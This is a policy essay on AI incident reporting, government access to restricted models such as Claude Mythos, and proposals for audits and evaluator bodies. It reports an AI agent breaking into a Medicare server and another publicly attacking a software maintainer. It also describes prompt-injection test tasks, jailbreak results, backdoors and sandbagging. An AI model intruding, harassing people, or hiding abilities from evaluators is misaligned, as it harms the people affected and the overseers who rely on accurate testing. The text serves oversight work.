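Some harms are ongoing, so there is no single event to report. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. They suggest borrowing from financial regulation, where a bank monitors its losses from fraud and raises the alarm when they exceed an agreed tolerance. For example, a regulator might accept that 4% of a model's answers to Swahili health questions are dangerous and set the tolerance at 5%. If an update pushed the rate to 8%, the developer would have to report it, even if nobody had traced a death to the model.

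That would give the health ministry in East Africa much of what it lacks, but it is a long way off because developers don't measure the same things in the same way. OpenAI counts signs of mental illness, while Anthropic measures how often conversations might weaken a user's ability to think and act independently. Both publish occasional studies instead of continuous figures.

The comparison has weaknesses. Ten incidents are a small sample, and other assessors might classify them differently. Gomez and colleagues write that the Grok images and the psychological harm both triggered escalation on severity, but that neither reached the required level in any single category of harm on the quantified scale. They also finished the work before the summer's breaches. Their closest case to the Medicare breach is an agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its code, which they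 judged to merit a warning to other states. The Medicare agent broke into a government server, so its case would probably have merited at least that.

### Confidential sharing and wider notice

The large developers want compulsory reporting to stay narrow. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, makes this case in its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It argues that broad definitions would bring regulators so many trivial reports that the serious ones would be hard to find. It wants the sharing of near misses and early warning signs to be voluntary and confidential, because companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or helping competitors. It also warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports when companies have to give a cause before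 they have found it.

The Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. They may use the information they receive only for safety and security. The Forum writes that the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it describes none of them, so outsiders cannot check this claim.

Penalties can discourage companies from looking for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records, and a company that expects a fine for everything it finds has a reason not to search. Lawmakers can deal with this by punishing late reports more heavily than the incidents themselves. Gomez and colleagues add that developers see most hazards first and have the least incentive to report them, which is a strong argument against leaving reporting to developers' discretion.

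The Medicare case also weakens the argument about deadlines. OpenAI took 29 days to send its first notice and still got an important detail wrong. A short warning in August, followed by a fuller report when the facts were clearer, would have let Services Australia start fixing the vulnerability about four weeks earlier. Other attackers could have exploited it in the meantime.

Confidentiality is a better reason to withhold technical details than to withhold the warning. Publishing the agent's method before the agency had repaired its server would have been reckless, and developers already limit what they reveal about newly found security weaknesses. But privately warning the right official in Canberra would have carried little of that risk. The Forum's exchange could not have delivered that warning, because its pilot includes only the member companies and Services Australia is not a member.

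If the weakness was in software that several countries use for their statistics, the other governments needed the warning about as urgently as Australia did. PM&C's review is mainly about what developers should tell Australia. Whether Australia should then tell New Zealand or Kenya is a separate question. Neither California nor the EU requires developers to tell those countries.

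## Claude Mythos in 2026: which governments could test a restricted model

Governments share methods, test questions and results for AI models through a network of public testing institutes. In 2026 several members of the network wanted to examine Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had kept off the general market because of its hacking abilities. Britain's institute published test results within a week of the announcement. The EU's cybersecurity agency waited five months, and for part of that time the US government barred foreigners from using the latest version.

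### What government evaluators already share

The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members renamed it in December 2025 and made the United Kingdom its coordinator, according to a British government press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

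Members have run three joint testing exercises.

| Exercise | Models | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension and general knowledge in 14 languages | Scores depended heavily on how each institute ran the test |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages | On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's |
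| July 2025 | Four unnamed models, one of them closed | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and hacking | The two models in the fraud and leak tests behaved safely in at most 57% and 35% of tasks in any language |

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same maths questions to the same model. Singapore found that it answered 89.9% correctly, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The three then exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. They traced the gap to differences in how much text the model was allowed to write and in how the software picked out its final answer, and Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

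On the reading test, the American institute scored the model at 82.7 and the British one at 73.3. The scores differed because the Americans had spent more time refining their instructions and had asked the model to reason step by step, not because either institute had made a mistake. Effort matters just as much in a test for dangerous abilities, because a developer that tries half-heartedly to get a model to hack something may wrongly conclude that it can't.

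For the second exercise, members translated more than 6,000 prompts. Vij and colleagues report that the two models did worst against jailbreaking, in which a user tries to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. The members released the test questions and scoring methods through an open-source toolkit, so anyone can run the tests on a newer model.

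In the third exercise, each agent received a task and some simulated tools for jobs such as reading files or sending messages. Some tasks were plainly criminal, and a safe agent would refuse them. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a planted instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger. A third kind carried an accidental risk, such as a request to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password. Kenya's institute wrote ten of the fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*.

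The agents did much worse than the chatbots in the second exercise, although the models and topics also differed. Automated grading was less reliable too. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that the two grading models disagreed with human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases. In the hacking tests, which Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran on two open models, the agents ran into faults in the test machines on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. The results may therefore understate the models' abilities.

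In July 2026 members also met in Seoul and completed their first joint best-practice document, for evaluators outside government and AI companies. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also summarises a paper by Canada's institute on what evaluators should share. The institute favours openness about a test's purpose and method but would withhold hazardous test questions and details of successful jailbreaks, because publishing these could help attackers and spoil the tests.

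None of this gives a member the right to see an unreleased model. All but one of the models used in the exercises had public weights, so members could test those models without special access from a developer. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes says that members "plan" to share the most relevant research results "as appropriate", so a member may still withhold what a developer has shown it in confidence.

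The United States, whose companies build most of the models that other members want to see, has its own aims in the network. Its institute helped lead the first exercise but is not among the participants listed for the second and third. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the institute, states in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that it takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values" and will continue to advocate for US interests.

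### Who could test Mythos in April

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on sale. The company said the model was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare (reported in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*). The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

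Anthropic gave access to Mythos through a programme called Project Glasswing. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that the core group was 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and that another 40 unnamed organisations also got the model. Anthropic also published a 244-page report on the model. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it had never before published such a report without selling the model. The rest of the world therefore had a lot of information about Mythos, but nearly all of it came from Anthropic.

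Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was able to test some of Mythos's cyber capabilities. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 73% of expert-level exercises in breaking into practice systems. No model had completed any exercise at this level before April 2025. The institute also had Mythos attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos finished the task in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

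UK AISI also said it could not tell from its tests whether Mythos could break into a well-defended system, because the simulated network had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Mythos failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system.

In May, a newer version finished the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial system in three of ten, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The rise from three to six on the company network is weak evidence of progress by itself, because two versions with the same true success rate of 45% would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The success on the industrial system is better evidence, because no model had completed it before.

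The British institute published its findings, so every government could read them, just as they can read the UN panel's report. But the German authorities needed access to Mythos, because they could not tell from a published score whether the model would find flaws in the software that runs German hospitals.

According to The Decoder, *Politico* asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about Mythos and found that only Germany's was in talks with Anthropic. The German agency had learned something about how the model worked from the talks, but they had not led to a test. The EU's AI Office was in regular contact with Anthropic under the EU's Code of Practice but would not say whether they had discussed Mythos. The EU and France belong to the same network of evaluators as Britain, but neither had obtained the model through it.

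Observers explained Europe's position in two ways. Laura Caroli, who had helped draft the AI Act, thought the EU was left out because the model was not on the market, so the Act's duties did not yet apply to Anthropic. This is debatable, since EU guidelines count some internal uses of a model as placing it on the market. The Decoder put more weight on the capacity to evaluate models. Britain's institute had £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, and could pay above normal government rates. It had tested at least 16 models, three of them before launch. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in total but had struggled to hire experts and fill senior posts.

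Yoshua Bengio told *Politico* he was deeply concerned that companies, not regulators, were deciding how to handle the risks.

Some people doubted that the risks were so large. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. If the sceptics were right, European agencies lost less by waiting than they feared. But without the model, the agencies also had to rely on other people's tests to judge whether the sceptics were right.

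### Europe asks for access

Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access to Mythos after learning that it had found flaws in systems that European banks use every day, The Next Web reports. No European institution could see the findings. If banks in New York and Frankfurt ran the same software but only the New York bank had Mythos, it could start protecting itself while the Frankfurt bank waited for the software's maker to fix the flaw.

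Anthropic declined an invitation to meet members of the European Parliament in May, reportedly because of the short notice. The AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told a parliamentary committee on 6 May that talks with the company had not led to access. According to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it received access if it needed it.

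Other officials at the hearing were calmer. Hans de Vries, a former member of the management board of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, said that companies were already finding and repairing flaws with less sophisticated models. Despina Spanou of the Commission said that the issue was bigger than one model and that Europe should apply the cybersecurity laws it already had. Their advice was sound whether or not the EU got access to Mythos, but it didn't address the finance ministers' questions about particular flaws that Mythos had already found.

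In the week of 11 May, George Osborne, a former British finance minister who was leading the talks for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission to offer access to a new OpenAI model that could also find security flaws. He said the aim was to ensure that European institutions, utilities and other important infrastructure were properly defended. LaCasse also describes the offer as a competitor's attempt to present itself as an alternative to Anthropic. The Commission benefited from this rivalry but could not rely on it, because a company with no competitor at the same level would have less reason to make such an offer.

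At the end of May, Commission officials travelled to San Francisco to ask Anthropic for access to the model, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Within days, the company told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA would be the first EU agency with access.

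The two sides still had to settle the terms. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quotes a source who said that the priority was a framework for secure access on the European side. Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that they were also discussing how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos. An agency that uses a model on a company's servers to look for weaknesses in its own systems may have to reveal those weaknesses to the company. An evaluator in a non-host state could therefore give sensitive information to a firm that is subject to another government's legal orders.

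### The American order of 12 June

In the second week of June, Anthropic launched two new models. Mythos 5 was again available only to selected organisations, while Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, was released to the public. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

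The department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence. The law firm Mayer Brown calls this an unprecedented extension of export controls to AI models and to providing access to them (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut off both models for everybody. Woodward and Rogoyski point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any remedy under their contracts.

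The letter did not explain why the restriction was necessary. It threatened criminal and civil penalties and cited laws on civilian technology that others could use for intelligence purposes, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The fullest early account of the government's concern came from Anthropic, the company it had restricted. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it believed officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. It said it had received only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It added that the US government, UK AISI and private testers had helped it probe Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch,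 without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The company had a commercial interest in playing down the jailbreak. But the government published nothing that would have let an outsider judge whether Anthropic was right, so a minister in Berlin or Nairobi had only an unexplained order and Anthropic's account of it to go on.

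The order affected users unevenly. The security firms Dragos and Cisco were among the early testers who kept access to the older preview version, while ENISA was cut off (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). ENISA had received Anthropic's offer less than two weeks earlier and had apparently not begun testing. Some members of the US Congress were uneasy. According to an 18 June letter to the department, its action appeared to be a significant new use of export-control law and raised important questions for the rest of the American AI industry (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

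### How the order ended

The department relaxed the order in two stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to its foreign staff and to organisations listed in an annex, including their foreign employees. All the listed organisations were American, according to *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a commentary from the London think tank Chatham House. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend Mythos to more organisations, including some abroad.

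Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means a technology reaching someone other than the approved user. Lutnick also wrote of working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

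In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, and to cooperate with the government, according to a letter seen by Reuters and reported by the German broadcaster DW. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that in the earlier letter of 26 June, the company's commitment extended to "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, without further detail. The word "releases" matters to other countries because it could give Washington a say in which foreign governments get a model. It could also mean only that Anthropic will tell Washington about a launch in advance, and the published wording does not settle which.

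### Early access for the US government

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order that asked AI companies to voluntarily give the government 30 days to test their models before general release. According to Chatham House, an earlier version reportedly set the period at 90 days, but companies lobbied against it. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request.

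If companies comply, the US government can study a new model for a month before its public release, and before any foreign evaluator that lacks its own agreement can start. The government has disclosed little about how it uses that month. In *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US*, Whitford (2026) reports that by July technology companies and policy groups were complaining about the lack of transparency, and that civilian and intelligence agencies did not seem to be coordinating with each other. Whitford expects the complaints to continue. If American companies find the process opaque, most foreign governments probably do too.

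Chatham House thinks restricting foreign access was a mistake even from an American point of view. The restrictions shut out allied governments' AI safety institutes, which weakens the evidence everyone would need in a shared emergency such as an AI-enabled financial crash. Holding back a finished model just before release also doesn't slow development of the next one, and similar abilities will spread anyway.

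There is a reasonable case for limiting access to Mythos, because a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, and every additional user adds a risk of leaks. Chatham House also lists anxiety about China among the motives for American policy. These concerns justify vetting users carefully, which Project Glasswing was already doing, but they do not explain why an American company's security team should be a safer user than the EU's cybersecurity agency. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that such tools are valuable for defence only if access to them is reliable and uninterrupted. An agency that builds its routine around Mythos and then loses it for eighteen days may be worse off than one that had planned to do without it.

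### Access in September, and a refusal

On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. This was three months after the model's release to selected partners in June (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026) and five months after the first announcement in April. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to ENISA within about a week of releasing it on 3 September. The agency had already received an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026).

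The Commission has not said whether its new legal powers, which took effect on 2 August, secured the access to Mythos 5. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* argues that the answer matters for the next model, because access granted as a favour after five months of pressure sets a poor precedent for a regulator that could have used its powers. Regnier credited "constructive collaboration" with Anthropic, in an email quoted in Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

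Neither side has disclosed which configuration ENISA received. This matters because a version with its safeguards switched off can give very different results from one that refuses dangerous requests. ENISA did not get the newest version, Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had given to approved partners on 1 September with looser safeguards.

The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI before the model's release, while giving it to comparable American organisations. It was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the decision caused concern in the British government, where officials feared that American developers were becoming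 protectionist. Anthropic had given no explanation when The Next Web published *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

This weakens the argument that Europe missed out in April mainly because it lacked expert staff. UK AISI had the staff, the money and a record of useful work on this family of models, but it still did not get access to 5.1. Expertise probably helps an institute get access and certainly helps it use the model well, but it does not guarantee access. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, such as a tight schedule or the view that 5.1 was a minor update, though neither would explain why American testers got it.

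### Kimi K3, a model anyone can download

Evaluators did not face the same obstacle with Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July. On 23 July, three weeks after the United States had lifted its restrictions on Mythos, UK AISI and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities.

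According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary of the results, Kimi K3 scored 32% on a benchmark that measures how well models turn known software flaws into working attacks. The previous best model with public weights scored 24%, and the leading closed models scored well above both. Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of break-in on none of the 41 tasks, compared with an average of 20 for the most capable closed models.

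The institutes also tested it on a 32-step exercise in a simulated company network, apparently the same one UK AISI had used for Mythos. The figures for closed models come from the leading American models in July, not from Mythos Preview in April.

| | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed, of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The institutes had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer could do less with them. Kimi K3's overall score is also quite uncertain because it rests on a single benchmark. Even so, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6's 16 in the April tests. Opus 4.6 was about two months old then, which would put Kimi K3 roughly five months behind Anthropic's publicly available models on this one measure.

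Once the weights are public, a government needs nobody's permission to test the model. It can examine the model's internal workings, repeat the British and American tests, and write new ones in Swahili. Neither the US government nor Moonshot can take its copy away. But it does need enough hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. Holding them takes 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which a small institute might have to rent.

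Attackers can download the same weights, and the joint assessment found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. If evaluators discover a serious danger, they can warn people, but nobody can recall the copies. The weights also come without Moonshot's internal test records or any figures on how people use the model. The company can still keep its next model closed.

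## Proposals for confidential auditors, an evaluation consortium and a global observatory

A government can test a model without asking anyone if its weights are public, but the most capable models are closed, and their developers will not publish everything they know about them. Auditors could instead examine a developer's confidential records and publish only their conclusions. One older proposal would have a consortium decide who tests which model, and another would have a global observatory collect standardised data on AI without auditing anybody.

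### Auditors who see confidential records

Shareholders cannot inspect a company's bank records, so they rely on an auditor who can. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar audits of frontier AI developers, to check whether a company's safety claims are true and whether its practices meet its own policies, the law and the industry's best standards.

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, believes AI companies should not assess their own work, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). His new organisation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), promotes audits. He calls it a think tank in *The Launch of AVERI*.

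The auditors would examine the whole company, because a sound test of one model can give a false picture of the rest. A developer may guard its public chatbot well while its staff use a stronger version with fewer safeguards. An audit of ChatGPT alone, for example, would have missed the unreleased model that broke into Australia's Medicare website. An audit's findings may also stop being true if the company loosens a filter the next day, so Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when a company makes an important change.

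### Four levels of assurance

Some audits justify more confidence than others, and Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference explicit.

| Level and duration | Access | What an auditor might conclude | What an auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, and some internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Undisclosed models, or any deliberate concealment |
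| AAL-2, months | Grey-box access, detailed safety documents and staff interviews | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, or skilled fraud |
| AAL-3, several years | White-box access and the right to examine anything | The company has made no secret training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring system or the hardware |
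| AAL-4, continuous | Everything, with surprise inspections and physical checks of the chips | The company has kept to agreed limits, even on the assumption that it tried to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading inspection |

At AAL-1, the auditor relies mostly on the company's statements for anything outside the tests. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers directly, which can expose carelessness or reporting of only the flattering results. Only the top two levels are meant to catch a company that lies.

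Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. They guess that AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with heavy investment. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million a year for the higher levels.

AAL-4 borrows from arms control. The United States and China might one day agree on minimum safety standards, but neither is likely to let the other's officials inspect its companies in depth. Independent auditors could carry out the inspections instead. This would probably require government involvement and security clearances, so the two governments would have a large say in who the auditors were. Other countries would rely on auditors they had not chosen, though Brundage and colleagues say that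 auditors from several jurisdictions might have to take part.

### What evaluators miss when they can only ask questions

How much evaluators can learn about a model depends on the access its developer gives them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access, each including everything in the level before.

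| | AL1, black-box | AL2, grey-box | AL3, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Answers and written reasoning, including from versions with few safeguards | Probabilities of each next word, and further training on the evaluator's own data | Full view of the calculations inside the model |
| Information | Sensitive topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, and its safeguards | Methods behind the company's own tests, and the settings it runs the model with | Detailed contents of the datasets, and full internal test reports and transcripts |
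| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |

The scale is narrower than the assurance levels because it covers only tests for dangerous abilities, not how a company is run. The two also do not match exactly, since Brundage and colleagues would give auditors word probabilities at their lowest level, while Charnock and colleagues count these as grey-box access.

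Black-box testing is weak at finding rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks the question 1,000 times has less than a 10% chance of seeing that answer, and needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance. A model used by millions of people will produce it regularly. If evaluators can see the probability the model assigns to each word, they can multiply the probabilities of the words in the dangerous answer to get the chance of that exact wording, without waiting for it to appear. This is the minimum chance of the model giving the dangerous advice, because it could express the same advice in other words.

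Black-box tests are also unreliable at finding backdoors, where a model behaves well until its input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase, because evaluators who don't know the trigger have to guess it. A model may also underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. Grey-box access helps here because a little further training can bring out an ability that the model had not shown. Examining the model's internal calculations can also help, although as of January 2026 outside evaluators had tried this only on models with public weights, according to Charnock and colleagues.

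More access does not make up for too little time. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests but can rarely write new ones, and they would have little use for a thousand pages of internal documents. A test in Swahili would probably be among the first things they dropped.

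Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 today without much risk to their secrets. The Code requires only "appropriate" access, which they interpret as at least AL1.

### Who would choose and pay the auditors

Companies currently choose their own evaluators and negotiate a confidential contract with each. Brundage and colleagues would let private firms and non-profits do most audits, partly because governments struggle to match the industry's salaries. They want standard contracts, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms. Lead auditors could not own shares in the companies they audit.

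They are less sure about who should pay. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, had paid its auditor about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so a critical audit would have put both fees at risk. Financial auditors commonly limit how much of their income may come from one client, often to 10 or 15%. Such a limit would be hard to meet in frontier AI because there are few clients. A firm that audited only five developers, for equal fees, would get 20% of its income from each.

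Insurers, a regulator's fund, business customers or a levy on the industry could pay instead. Brundage and colleagues do not choose among these options, but they would require outside payment from AAL-3 upwards and wanted progress on the question by the end of 2026. They also propose a body to accredit and inspect the auditors, modelled on the US body that oversees financial auditors. Several governments could have the power to appoint and remove its board members, which could give non-host states influence over auditing standards even without a frontier developer of their own.

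A developer can still refuse an audit, since the proposal has no legal force. Once an audit has begun, the auditors should count any unjustified refusal to provide data against the company, as financial auditors do. The Decoder reports that pressure on companies would instead come from insurers and business customers. That pressure would not work on a developer with no customers, such as Safe Superintelligence.

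### What a health ministry would learn from an audit

The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report. "Relevant government bodies" could get a lightly edited version. The proposal leaves open whether a health ministry in another country would count as relevant. The public would get a summary of the scope, the assurance level and the conclusions, with a statement from the auditor that the summary was fair.

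The East African ministry would therefore learn which risks the auditors had examined, how thoroughly they had examined them and what they had taken on trust, as well as the pass or fail result. But the auditors might conclude only that the company had reported its medical tests honestly. The ministry would be reassured but still wouldn't know how well the model performed in Swahili or how many people were asking it about malaria.

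The ministry would learn more if it could choose what the audit tests. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits before they buy AI for uses such as health care. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda could jointly require a test of medical advice in Swahili before they buy a system. At the low end of the estimates, an AAL-1 audit would cost each country $100,000. The developer might decide that the sale was not worth the trouble, and the audit would not cover the chatbots people use on their own phones unless they were the same product.

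Auditors' access can also depend on where they are based. The American order of June 2026 would have cut off a British or Kenyan auditor's access to Anthropic's newest models partway through an audit. Chinese law restricts the transfer of important data abroad. Brundage and colleagues knew of no pre-release testing of Chinese models by outsiders.

### The consortium that researchers proposed in 2023

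In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) wanted to stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. They reasoned that if every model needs approval from some evaluator, the most lenient evaluators will get the most business. They listed six outside evaluators in September 2023, four of which had no publicly known partners among developers or governments.

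Gruetzemacher and colleagues propose that developers apply to an international consortium before training a model. The consortium would decide, mainly from the computing power involved, whether the model was at the frontier and needed the most cautious testing. It would then assign each risk to an accredited evaluator with the right skills. The evaluators would recommend approval or rejection, and the consortium would try to conceal their identities from the developer so that they would not lose future work for recommending rejection. The researchers concede that anonymity may be unrealistic in a field where most people know each other.

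The consortium would also fix prices, because otherwise evaluators might all study only the risks that are easiest to measure. Competition law generally forbids price-fixing, so the consortium would need help from regulators to do this. If an evaluator found a dangerous new ability, the consortium would quickly tell other evaluators and developers and coordinate a response, possibly including a pause in training.

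Gruetzemacher and colleagues left open whether the consortium would be funded by fees from developers or contributions from governments. One model was CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose member states pay in proportion to national income but have one vote each. On those terms, Kenya would pay far less than the United States and have an equal vote. The authors wanted experts and officials from poorer countries to help run the consortium, which would give those countries earlier and fuller information than a published summary. But a developer could stay out unless its own government required it to join.

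Nobody built the consortium, but parts of the idea exist separately. In December 2025, eight organisations, including METR, AVERI and RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards. All eight are in the United States or Britain. The public institutes' network runs joint tests and the Frontier Model Forum circulates warnings, but no international body does the most useful part of the plan, which was to assign evaluators to developers.

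### A global observatory

*The world needs a global AI observatory*, by Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, proposes an organisation that would gather facts about AI and leave decisions to governments. It would keep a database of incidents in a standard format, and a register of the most important AI systems, ranked by how many people they affect, how many hours people spend with them and how much is at stake. It would also collect data on AI's effects on jobs, education, media and health care, and publish a yearly report with forecasts for the next two or three years.

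The proposed global observatory would be modelled on the UN's climate panel. Governments, universities and scientific bodies would be its members and nominate its contributors. The UN's AI panel has since taken on something like the proposed yearly report, and the OECD already collects reports of AI incidents from the news. Neither keeps a register of how heavily people use each AI system.

The ministry would want that register most. It could show how many people in Kenya use a given chatbot and for how long, and a common format would make companies count health conversations the same way. The findings would be public, so a non-host state would receive figures it could analyse itself instead of an auditor's verdict.

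The observatory's weakness is that it would depend on developers to supply the figures. Mulgan and colleagues complain that much about AI is deliberately opaque, but they give the observatory no power to demand records and do not say who would pay for it. They suggest a channel for whistleblowers, which may reveal a hidden accident but is a poor way to collect monthly statistics. Companies, or the United States and China on their behalf, could decline to take part.

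An observatory would be more useful if it worked with auditors. A developer could report how many conversations about health users had with its AI in each language, and an auditor could confidentially check the count against company records. Other governments would then have figures they could trust without seeing what users wrote.

### How independent private evaluators are

These proposals assume that outsiders who depend on a company's cooperation will criticise it when they should. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, doubts that the present arrangements are independent enough. She points out that the non-profit METR receives free computing credits from developers, and that groups without such relationships often cannot get full access. She also criticises the US government's testing institute, which relies on voluntary agreements and describes itself as the industry's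 main point of contact in government.

METR has handled conflicts of interest over funding fairly well. It states that it is funded mainly by donations, takes no funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. It was less strict when Barnes wrote, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, that METR was "not immune from conflicting incentives" and was open to donations from individual employees within limits. AVERI is less strict than METR is now, since AVERI's first $7.5 million included money from people who work at AI companies.

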